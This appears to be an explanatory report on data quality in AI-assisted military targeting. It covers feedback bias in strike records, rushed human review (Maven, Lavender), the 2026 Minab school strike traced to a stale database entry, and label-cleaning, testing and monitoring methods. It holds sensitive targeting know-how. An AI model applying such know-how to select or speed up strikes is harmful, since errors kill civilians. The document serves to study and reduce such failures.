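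Feedback from strikes is also biased towards confirming the model's detections and the analysts' decisions. Suppose that, of the 45 launchers and 100 other objects the detector flagged, analysts approve 40 launchers and 10 other objects, and the command strikes all 50. Post-strike images show burnt wreckage, and assessors recognise only four of the ten mistakes. The record shows 46 correct strikes out of 50, or 92%, when the true figure is 80%. If the team retrains on this record, six wrecked lorries enter the training set labelled as launchers, and the five launchers that analysts rejected enter it labelled as background.

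The five launchers that the detector missed don't appear in the record. A random sample of unflagged objects is unlikely to include them, because they are only five of 9,855. A sample of 300 would have about a 14% chance of including at least one.

Some lessons also come only after people have been harmed. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran in a largely automatic mode, and Kane and Chaudhry write that this conditioned their operators to trust them. The Patriot had been tested for decades, so even long testing does not guarantee reliability.

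Field use works best as a test when mistakes do little harm and users discover them quickly. False alarms from a detector that sorts drone video for analysts meet both conditions, since an analyst can dismiss a wrongly flagged fuel tanker in seconds. Field use works less well for testing a detector that nominates targets for immediate attack, because its mistakes can do serious harm and take longer to discover.

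### What does human review add when time is short?

The usual safeguard is that a person approves every strike. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewer makes different mistakes from the model. The table shows how three kinds of reviewer would judge the detector's 45 launchers and 100 false alarms. The careful ones judge 84% of launchers correctly, a figure taken from the results for analysts in the 2024 evaluations.

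| Reviewer | Launchers approved | False alarms approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| Careful, and right about 84% of false alarms | 38 | 16 | 70% |
| Careful, but fooled by half of the false alarms | 38 | 50 | 43% |
| Hurried, approves 95% of everything | 43 | 95 | 31% |

A careful reviewer more than doubles precision but also rejects seven real launchers. The benefit shrinks if reviewers mistake the same fuel tankers for launchers as the model does, which is likely when both work from the same blurred image. A reviewer who approves nearly everything improves precision by almost nothing, although the paperwork would show a human decision in every case. Review can't recover launchers the model missed, because reviewers never see them.

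There is evidence that reviewers under pressure approve almost automatically. According to Kraus, one officer described agreeing with Maven's conclusions in "a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'" The Israeli military's Lavender system flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. +972 Magazine, whose investigation Kane and Chaudhry cite, reported that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision and that officers put the error rate at 10%. At that rate, about 3,700 people were wrongly flagged. The Israeli military disputes parts of the report. Lavender identified people rather than vehicles, but 20 seconds is little time to find independent evidence about either.

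Automation bias is the tendency to over-trust a machine's output. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) cite research on it and on action bias, a preference for acting over waiting. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add confirmation bias, which makes operators more willing to accept an alert that fits what they expected, such as a launcher alert at a suspected launcher site.

American intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour, which would leave little time for review. If a cell of 20 people shared the work equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Pentagon doctrine requires positive identification, an estimate of civilian harm and a legal review before a commander approves a strike. GZERO Media (2026), summarising an interview with Manson, warned that the ability to cross-check is eroding as the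 process speeds up. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio (2026) reported in Military Times.

CSIS is more optimistic and argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. It says staff once spent most of their time gathering data from separate systems, so a force could use the hours saved to look at each target more carefully. Software can also catch what a reviewer overlooks. Shortly before one American drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in under a second, according to *Point, click, destroy*.

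Commanders decide whether the saved time goes into checking, and those who measure success in targets per hour have a reason to use it for more targets. Kane and Chaudhry want experiments that measure how closely operators examine alerts at the pace of real operations. Testers could add known false alarms to the queue and count how many the reviewers reject. Reviewers also need information that the model did not use, such as a new image from another sensor. If they have only the same image and the same old database entry, even ten minutes of review may not reveal a mistake.

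## What does the strike on the school in Minab show about stale data?

On 28 February 2026, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A US intelligence database reportedly still listed the school as part of a naval base. The case is good evidence that an out-of-date record can stay in a database for years and then go uncorrected in a hurried targeting process. No public evidence shows that a model trained on bad data misread an image of the school.

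### The strike and the death toll

The Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. At least two missiles hit it on the first morning of Operation Epic Fury, while teachers were sending pupils home because war had begun. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, including 123 children aged 13 or under. The Minab prosecutor's count of 156, which replaced an earlier count of 168, includes 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Higher figures are still used, including the reported toll of 175 in an October letter to Hegseth from the Office of Representative Crow (2026).

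In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might explain the mistake. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. As of June, according to Airwars, it had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

### How the record went out of date

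The Pentagon's preliminary inquiry found that a fence had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016, according to Defense One (2026). *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) notes that the school also had its own entrance, a playground and sports markings years before the attack. The school had a public website too, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

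The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that at least one American analyst flagged the change in 2019, in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times, but no one updated its entry. In a letter, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) asks the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting such concerns, and what happens to a target after someone raises one.

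The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dates from about 2019, at least three years after the fence went up, and should have shown the change, so its age can't be the whole explanation. The building's category was probably older than the imagery, and nobody with the power to change it took a fresh look at the imagery.

Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, created the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to the Times report that Human Rights Watch (2026) summarised. In a July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen wrote that critical databases contained warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, but senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two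 of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The warnings were part of the platform that staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

These accounts rest largely on anonymous officials, but they are consistent with each other. They describe two separate failures. A correction never reached the main database, and commanders chose not to act on a warning. Better curation could have prevented the first failure but not necessarily the second, because the records apparently carried a sign that they were old. Recording the date of the last check helps only if an old date stops someone from using the record.

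Haste is also harder to justify for a building than for a mobile launcher, which may leave within the hour. This building had stood in the same place for years, and the attacking side set the date of the first strikes. Even if commanders had little notice of that date, reviewers had about a decade to correct the entry.

The laws of war limit how far a commander can rely on such an entry. Human Rights Watch says an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Recent satellite images, an analyst's note and a public website make more checking feasible. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school was "clearly identifiable" and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence", according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The State Department said it did not consider the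 mission's report credible.

### Did AI help to cause the strike?

In September, Bloomberg published a detailed account of the Pentagon inquiry, citing officials familiar with its findings. According to Chennamkulath's summary, the inquiry identified outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The headline's claim that a human made the final call is the personal belief of David Petraeus, a retired general.

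The software could have "recommended" the school in more than one way. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The software could therefore have ranked the school's existing entry high on a list without analysing any image. Alternatively, a computer-vision model could have classified the school as a military building in a satellite image. Only the second would be a failure of target recognition. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that the mistake was probably due to an intelligence error on the target list, which fits the first explanation better.

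The Decoder also reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was part of the Maven Smart System and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. This does not establish that Claude suggested the school, but if it did, the stale entry would be enough to explain why. A language model that reads a record listing a naval facility has no evidence that the record is wrong unless it also receives the 2019 note or a recent picture.

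Others think the attention to AI is misplaced. In *Kill Chain*, Baker (2026) complained that early coverage ignored Maven and focused on whether Claude had selected the school, a question Baker considered almost unrelated to reality. Baker blamed the "automated bureaucratic machinery" of targeting as a whole. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also cites sources who held people responsible. It explains that human reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had asked for one.

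Baker and Semafor's sources make a strong case that the error began with a wrong entry that was years old. Officers working from a paper list with the same entry could have struck the same building.

Bloomberg's account may also be right, because software can contribute to a mistake without being its source. Semafor describes Maven as condensing hours or days of planning into minutes. If a force uses that speed to attack more targets on the first day, people must check more records in the same time. Defense One argued that this happened, and that Maven let the process move faster than people could validate its steps. But Defense One inferred the cause from the outcome. If CNN's sources are right that commanders bypassed the warnings, the missing checks were at least partly a choice, and commanders could have used the same software with a shorter list and more time for each target.

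Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what the planners saw. If Maven displayed the building as a confirmed military site and hid the age of the record, its design is partly to blame. If it displayed the warning and someone dismissed it, most of the fault lies with the people using Maven.

The full inquiry might answer this, but the Pentagon does not appear to have released it. Lawmakers cited by Cohen say the officer in charge submitted an initial version to Central Command in April. In June, senators proposed withholding much of Hegseth's office travel budget until Congress received the unredacted investigation, the Associated Press (2026) reported. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the inquiry would not be published until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. Crust News, summarising Bloomberg's report, said that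 the inquiry had been nearly finished for months and that it blamed flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and overreliance on AI.

### How would the same record become a wrong label?

It is not publicly known whether any model was trained on the Minab entry, but one could have been. Suppose a team wants a model that recognises military compounds in satellite images. To save time, it matches the coordinates in the target database to an image archive and labels each image of a listed site "military".

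If the archive has one picture of the site per month from 2010 to 2025, and the building became a separate school at the start of 2016, 120 of the 192 labels would be wrong. Many of these would be on clear pictures of a playground and a separate entrance, and similar errors did the most damage in the experiments by Oyen and colleagues.

One mislabelled school would hardly affect a model trained on thousands of sites, but a pattern of such errors would. Suppose the archive contains 40 former military buildings that are now schools or clinics, and the database still lists 25 of them as military. If all 40 look alike to the model and it learns the labels perfectly, it will give each a score of 25 ÷ 40, or about 0.63. With a threshold of 0.5, it will flag all 40 as military. It would also flag similar schools elsewhere, even if they had never been on a target list.

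Testing would probably not reveal this if the test labels came from the same database. The trained model could also falsely reassure planners. They might use it to check a site's database entry and treat a match as independent confirmation, although the model had learned its answer from that database.

### What did Central Command change?

Central Command's main response has been to use more AI to check its intelligence. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System after the strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The command also uses more open-source intelligence and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets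 before anyone authorises a strike.

A rough calculation shows why automated checks could be worthwhile. Suppose one site in 200 changes its use each year. Among 1,000 records that nobody has checked for seven years, about 34 would be wrong, compared with five after one year. If the software flags 90% of the wrong records and 5% of the correct ones, analysts would examine about 79 sites instead of 1,000 and find about 31 of the 34 errors, provided they recognise each one. Bloomberg's account, as The Yeshiva World relays it, gives no measured rates, so the real system may do much better or worse.

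Open-source intelligence may be the most useful of the additions, because a school's website is independent of the military database. At Minab, comparing the database only with reports derived from it would probably show that they agree.

The changes leave two weaknesses. Maven can't correct the authoritative intelligence databases, so a person still has to act on each flag and make sure the main entry changes. That step failed with the analyst's note in 2019. Flags also work only if commanders stop for them, and CNN's sources described commanders going ahead despite warnings already in the system. The Yeshiva World reports that some defence officials and outside experts still fear deadly errors from outdated intelligence.

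The command's civilian-harm team, whose job is to know where civilians are, has also shrunk from ten people to one, according to officials who spoke to The Intercept (2026). According to the letter from Crow's office, the wider civilian-harm programme was meant to map places such as schools and gymnasiums. It is unknown whether a full team would have caught the stale Minab entry, but it could have supplied information that the target database lacked.

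The public also doesn't know how many other targets had records as old as the school's. Cooper told senators in May that the campaign's 13,629 munitions had led to one active investigation of civilian casualties. The number of investigations can't serve as an error rate for the target list. Crow's letter cites another first-day strike, on a youth sports hall in Lamerd, but the Pentagon denies responsibility for it.

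The findings from Minab could help the command search for similar entries, but the command has limited who can see them. Cohen's sources said only a handful of officers could see what investigators had learned from interviews, although the information might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. They also said the Pentagon had not, as of early July, ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage and that the two could not run at the same time, but one of the sources said the Pentagon could have done both at once.

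## Which checks are worth making when time is short?

Reviewers can remove many of an archive's errors in a few days if they check the labels most likely to be wrong. In the illustration below, reviewing the most suspicious tenth of the labels takes 83 hours and cuts the error rate from 8% to 3.2%, while reviewing all of them takes 833 hours. Most of that gain disappears if the model that flags suspicious labels has learned the labellers' mistakes. The launcher command should therefore start with checks that don't depend on the model.

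No published study seems to have compared all these checks on one military archive, so the order in the table, from most to least protection per hour, is a judgement. The times are rough guesses for the launcher team.

| Check | Staff time | Fault it addresses | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small independent test set | Days | Poor accuracy in tested conditions | Rare conditions, backdoors |
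| Limits on first use | Hours | Use in untested conditions | New camouflage in familiar conditions |
| Expiry dates on records | Hours, if dates exist | Out-of-date labels | Labels that were always wrong |
| Ranked label review | About 80 hours | Isolated wrong labels | Mistakes the model has learned |
| Extra labellers on hard cases | About 100 hours more | One reviewer's slips | Mistakes all reviewers make |
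| Training that discounts suspect labels | Hours, plus computing | Random errors | Consistent errors |
| Monitoring and rollback | Hours every week | Bad updates, sudden changes | Launchers nobody knows it missed |

### A small test set and a random sample

The first check is to test the model on a few hundred confirmed images from outside the archive, because without them the team can't tell whether any other check has helped. A civilian example is RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for sorting scanned documents by type. Its 400,000 pages come from lawsuits against tobacco companies and, like the launcher archive, weren't collected for machine learning. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found that 35% of the 40,000 pages in its usual test set have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. Just 1,002 pages from other sources were enough to reveal a drop of up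 to 28 points for models that used only the page image.

Test labels are worth checking before training labels, because errors in them can make the worse of two models look better. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, using small photographs with 40% of the labels wrong. One model scored 46.5% against the faulty labels and 65.8% against the correct ones, while the other scored 45.9% and 69.9%.

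The team should also check a random sample of the archive's own labels. At 30 seconds each, 400 labels take a little over three hours. If 8% of them are wrong, the margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points. Sampling each class and condition separately is better still, since the label error rate in RVL-CDIP ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters. Sampling can understate the problem a little. Larson and Leach found an error rate of 8.1% in their earlier sample of 16,000 pages and 9.0%, counted the same way, in their full review. They suggest that people notice some errors only after seeing many similar pages.

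### Limits on first use

After testing, the command can restrict the detector to the conditions the tests covered. Engineers list the approved sensors, heights, viewing angles, terrain and seasons, and the software withholds alerts for anything outside the list. With such a list, someone would have had to decide to extend it before using models from Afghanistan over Philippine jungle.

The command can then widen the detector's role in stages. At first, analysts search the same footage as the detector without seeing its alerts, which reveals some of the launchers it misses. Next, they see the alerts as suggestions for where to look. Alerts can lead to target nominations only in the last stage. The team should write down in advance what result ends each stage, such as finding at least 85 of 100 confirmed launchers. Otherwise, a busy command will probably move to the next stage on schedule,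 whatever the results. Published measurements of how much staging helps are hard to find, so the case for it rests mainly on how little extra work it takes.

A model can also leave unfamiliar images unclassified. In the simplest version, an image goes to an analyst if its highest class score is below a threshold. Larson and Leach tested this on 2,915 pages that belonged to none of RVL-CDIP's categories, with the threshold set to accept 95% of valid pages. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, still accepted 67% of the pages it should have refused. Valid pages from new sources had lower scores, so accepting 95% of them required a lower threshold, and the model then accepted more than 92% of the pages it should have refused.

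The National Academies committee likewise concluded that models can't reliably detect data unlike their training data. A check similar to what Shaya suggested, which refuses images by their recorded angle or height, is more dependable because it doesn't use the model's own scores. But it won't help with a new kind of netting filmed from a familiar angle.

### Provenance and expiry dates

The entry for the Minab school stayed in use for years after it became wrong. A provenance record would show who labeled an entry, what source they used, and when someone last confirmed the label. An expiry date would take the entry out of use until someone confirmed it again.

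A correct label on a training image stays correct as the image ages, but a label can be wrong if it comes from a report about the site on a different day. If a launcher has a 2% chance of leaving its depot each day, a report that it is there has a 96% chance of still being right after two days and a 94% chance after three. A team that will accept 5% of such labels being wrong should use the report only for pictures taken within two days of it.

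Data on buildings can be much older. If one building in 200 changes its use each year, data up to about ten years old stays within a 5% error limit. For a list of targets to strike, a commander might accept no more than 1% error, which limits the data's age to about two years.

Applying an expiry-date rule takes an afternoon if the archive contains the dates, though the team loses some training examples. Archives often lack them. The Department of the Air Force admits that it lacks standard metadata and doesn't enforce its data retention policies. Expiry dates also can't catch a label that was wrong from the start, and they offer little protection if staff renew records without looking at them. The evidence for expiry dates comes from cases like Minab, not from experiments.

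### Finding the most suspicious labels

The team can now start correcting labels. One of the most prominent ways to find likely errors, according to *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out in *Confident Learning*. It works like this:

1. Split the labelled images into, say, five parts. Train a model on four of them and use it to score the fifth. Repeat until every image has scores from a model that did not train on it.
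2. For each class, take the images with that label and average their scores for it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each image, find the classes whose thresholds its scores reach. If there are several, choose the one with the highest score. If there are none, leave the image out of the count.
4. Count the images in a table, with rows for the given label and columns for the class chosen in step 3. Images whose label and chosen class differ are suspected errors. Scaling each row to the number of images with that label gives an estimate of how many errors of each kind the archive contains.
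5. Review the suspected errors, starting with the images that have the lowest scores for their own label. Northcutt and colleagues remove suspected errors before training, but a team with reviewers can correct them instead.

The separate thresholds help with classes that are hard to see. Suppose images labelled "launcher" have an average launcher score of 0.45, because many are blurred, and images labelled "background" have an average background score of 0.95. One image labelled "background" scores 0.48 for launcher and 0.52 for background. Confident learning flags this label because 0.48 is above the launcher threshold of 0.45 and 0.52 is far below the background threshold of 0.95, although a check based only on the higher score would accept it. In ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, 645 pictures of missiles had the vaguer label "projectile", by the method's estimate.

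Step 1 is essential, because a model trained for long enough on wrong labels will reproduce them. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on photographs with 40% of the labels wrong until the networks had learned at least 99% of the wrong labels. Comparing the networks' predictions with the labels then revealed at most 1% of the errors.

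Their own method calculates how each image would change the model's adjustable numbers if training continued. A lorry labelled "launcher" produces a pattern of changes that fits neither class well, but relabelling it "lorry" makes the pattern fit. The method found 31–72% of the wrong labels, and at least 94% of the labels it flagged were wrong. It can check 5,000 images in under half a minute without retraining, which would suit a force that receives a finished model along with its training data. The data's owner can also run the calculation and send an auditor only a few numbers per image. That might allow outside checks on a platform such as Avengers Labs, where developers can't copy the data.

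### An illustration with 100,000 labels

In an invented example, an archive has 100,000 labels, 8% of them wrong, and each takes 30 seconds to review. Reviewing them all would take about 833 hours. A model ranks the labels by how likely they are to be wrong, and the top tenth contains 60% of the errors. Reviewing only that tenth takes about 83 hours and corrects 4,800 of the 8,000 errors, leaving 3,200 wrong labels, or 3.2% of the archive.

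| Labels reviewed | Hours | Errors corrected | Corrected per hour | Error rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | 83 | 800 | 10 | 7.2% |
| The most suspicious tenth | 83 | 4,800 | 58 | 3.2% |
| The other nine-tenths, afterwards | 750 | 3,200 | 4 | 0% |

Finding 60% of the errors is optimistic but possible. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four standard photograph collections, with at least 11 people judging each object, and tested how well automatic rankings found the original errors. The best ranking found 44–62% of them, and 28–57% of its suggestions were right. This ranking, one of the simplest, listed objects that a detector had found but the labels lacked, starting with the highest-confidence detections. Specialised methods that had done well on artificial errors did worse. Bernhardt and colleagues found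 their ranking up to four times as effective as random selection. In the illustration, a ranking that effective would correct 3,200 errors and leave an error rate of 4.8%.

Most of the errors that Penquitt and colleagues found were missing boxes, which are also a likely problem in the launcher archive. A ranking can include a missing box only where the detector found something. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of pedestrians in street scenes, reported that automatic methods missed up to 66% of the label errors.

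### When the model shares the labellers' mistakes

Ranking labels by loss fails when labellers have consistently made the same mistake. In the earlier netting example, they missed 60% of the launchers under nets, and the model learned to give those launchers a score of 0.40. A wrong "background" label on one of them then has a loss of −ln 0.60, or 0.51, while a correct "launcher" label has a loss of −ln 0.40, or 0.92. The correct labels therefore rank as more suspicious than the wrong ones, and automatically deleting the most suspicious labels would remove correctly labelled launchers under nets.

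In the illustration, suppose 5,000 of the 8,000 errors are of this kind and none of them reach the top tenth. If 60% of the other 3,000 do, reviewers would correct only 1,800 errors in 83 hours, leaving an error rate of 6.2%. They would still find that nearly one in five of the labels they checked was wrong, so the work would seem to be going well.

RVL-CDIP had this problem. Its makers never published definitions of the categories, and Larson and Leach found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong, often in the same direction. Of the "letter" pages they relabelled, 84% were memos. Confident learning was poor at finding these errors because the models had learned the same confusion. Some pages contain only a notice that an image is not available online, and most of these are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified every such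 page in the test set as an advertisement. Seven volunteers spent about two years going through all 400,000 pages to find the errors.

Two precautions help and take little time. One is to write a definition of each class before the review starts, including what to do with netting and decoys. The other is to check 1,000 random labels from the nine-tenths that looked safe, which takes about eight hours. About 36 will be wrong if the ranking worked as hoped, compared with about 69 if the model makes the same mistakes as the labellers. For this check to work, the reviewers must be able to see what the first labellers missed, perhaps by using images from a second sensor.

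### How many people should check each label?

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they correct 90% of the wrong labels but wrongly change 5% of the right ones, reviewing the most suspicious tenth of the archive leaves an error rate of 3.9%. Reviewing the whole archive would leave 5.4%, because the reviewers would wrongly change 4,600 correct labels. At these rates, checking adds more errors than it removes wherever fewer than about 5% of the labels are wrong.

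Penquitt and colleagues found a similar effect in their pedestrian study. In their quickest scheme, 11 people each answered one question about every box, which took a combined 38 seconds per box. This scheme introduced several hundred new errors, and they concluded that low-quality review adds more errors than it removes. A better scheme split the question in two and asked more people about disputed boxes, which raised the labour to 78 seconds per box. At that rate, reviewing the 10,000 most suspicious labels would take 216 hours instead of 83.

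Extra opinions are therefore best kept for hard cases. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated this by drawing new labels for an image, one at a time, from answers people had already given, until one answer had a majority. Their ranking put clear errors ahead of ambiguous images, which need more opinions. In the illustration, having two people check each of the 10,000 labels and a third settle disagreements would take 178 hours, 95 more than using one reviewer, and leave an error rate of 3.4%. The extra checking would remove about six errors an hour, compared with 49 for the first reviewer. This assumes the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

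Hiding the existing label from reviewers helps keep their judgments independent. In Penquitt and colleagues' 2026 tests, suggesting an answer raised that answer's share of the votes by 17 percentage points for kitchen objects and by 6 points in one collection of street scenes, but did not raise it in another collection of street scenes.

### Training that discounts suspect labels

Training methods that discount suspect labels take computing time but little staff time. Fu and colleagues' radar experiments showed that these methods handle random label errors much better than labels that confuse similar-looking objects.

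Methods designed for noisy labels can also reduce accuracy when most labels are right. When Fu and colleagues gave a fifth of their training images the label of a similar vehicle, plain training reached 95% accuracy, compared with 91% for co-teaching, 87% for DivideMix and 86% for ELR. When a fifth of the labels were wrong at random and the test images were taken at a steeper angle than the training images, plain training reached 91% and co-teaching 79%, although Fu and colleagues' own method exceeded 99%. A team that uses one of these methods should therefore also train a model without it and compare the two on the independent test set.

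Correcting labels can help more than discounting them. On small photographs with 30% of the labels wrong, Bernhardt and colleagues reached 64% accuracy with plain training and 67% with ELR. Plain training reached 71% after a simulated review relabelled about a third of the images, chosen by ranking. Pretraining on the images without labels raised accuracy to 79%, even with the label errors left in. A command with years of unlabelled video could try this, although Shaya's results suggest it may also teach the model more about the background.

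### Monitoring and rollback

The National Academies committee recommended software that monitors a model's performance in use and responds when performance drops. A simple version counts how many alerts analysts dismiss. If they usually dismiss 30 out of 100 alerts each week, chance alone would rarely push the number above 44, so a week with 50 dismissals should prompt an investigation. Analysts already make these decisions, so counting them takes almost no extra work.

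Dismissals reveal nothing about missed launchers, however. The team can run a fixed set of confirmed launcher images through the system every week to check whether a software update has broken something. To notice a change in the enemy's behaviour, analysts also have to search some new footage by hand, preferably footage of sites where they expect launchers.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the model. To make this possible, the team has to keep each version with its alert threshold, test results and a list of its training data, and record which version produced each alert. If an update starts flagging every fuel tanker, operators can restore the previous version within minutes, and engineers can trace the data that caused the problem. Rollback is little help when the enemy starts using new netting, because the old version probably can't recognise it either. The command then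 has to narrow the detector's approved uses or switch it off.

### What needs lasting investment?

One team can do most of this quickly. Four people could finish the 83 hours of review in about three working days, but only if they have security clearances, the images have dates, and the contract allows training on them. No team can arrange all of that in a week.

A shared labelling service would keep cleared, trained reviewers available between projects. Common formats would let one team use another's labels without converting them or guessing what they mean. The Air Force plans automatic tagging for all its data sources and a centrally funded catalogue covering every classification level. It also admits that its people know too little about data standards when they buy equipment, starting when they write the requirements. If a drone contract doesn't require each frame to include the camera's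 angle and height, later teams may be unable to enforce limits on use. The contract must also secure the right to train on the footage, as Kane and Chaudhry pointed out.

Independent test ranges take the longest to set up because they need real vehicles, aircraft time and staff who don't work for the model's developer. Collecting the images for ATRNet-STAR took eight people six months, so it makes little sense for each project to start from nothing.

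### Do light checks become bureaucratic delay?

One objection is that small checks rarely stay small. An office adds a form, then a signature, then a meeting, and nobody has a reason to remove any of them. The Air Force's complaint about its own excessive documentation rules gives this some support. Waiting for approval can also take longer than the check itself. If a monthly board has to approve the three-day label review, the average wait is about two weeks. A fixed time limit would help, as would a rule that the team reports its results without waiting for permission to continue.

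Supporters of curation reply that reusable infrastructure makes later projects faster. The Air Force says that building a separate connection for each data exchange causes delays and unnecessary copies, but gives no figures. Larson and Leach have released their corrected labels, so other researchers can use them without repeating two years of work. Training on those labels improved every model they retrained by 1.6 to 9.6 points on pages from new sources, averaged across categories. These gains are good evidence that corrected data is worth sharing, though they measure accuracy, not time saved.

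Public figures on how long checks have delayed military AI projects are also hard to find. Which checks are worth making probably depends on how many projects share the setup work. If a labelling service takes 3,000 hours to set up and saves each project 200, it takes 15 projects to recover the setup time. A department with a hundred projects would save 17,000 hours overall, but a programme manager who set up the service for a single project would lose 2,800.
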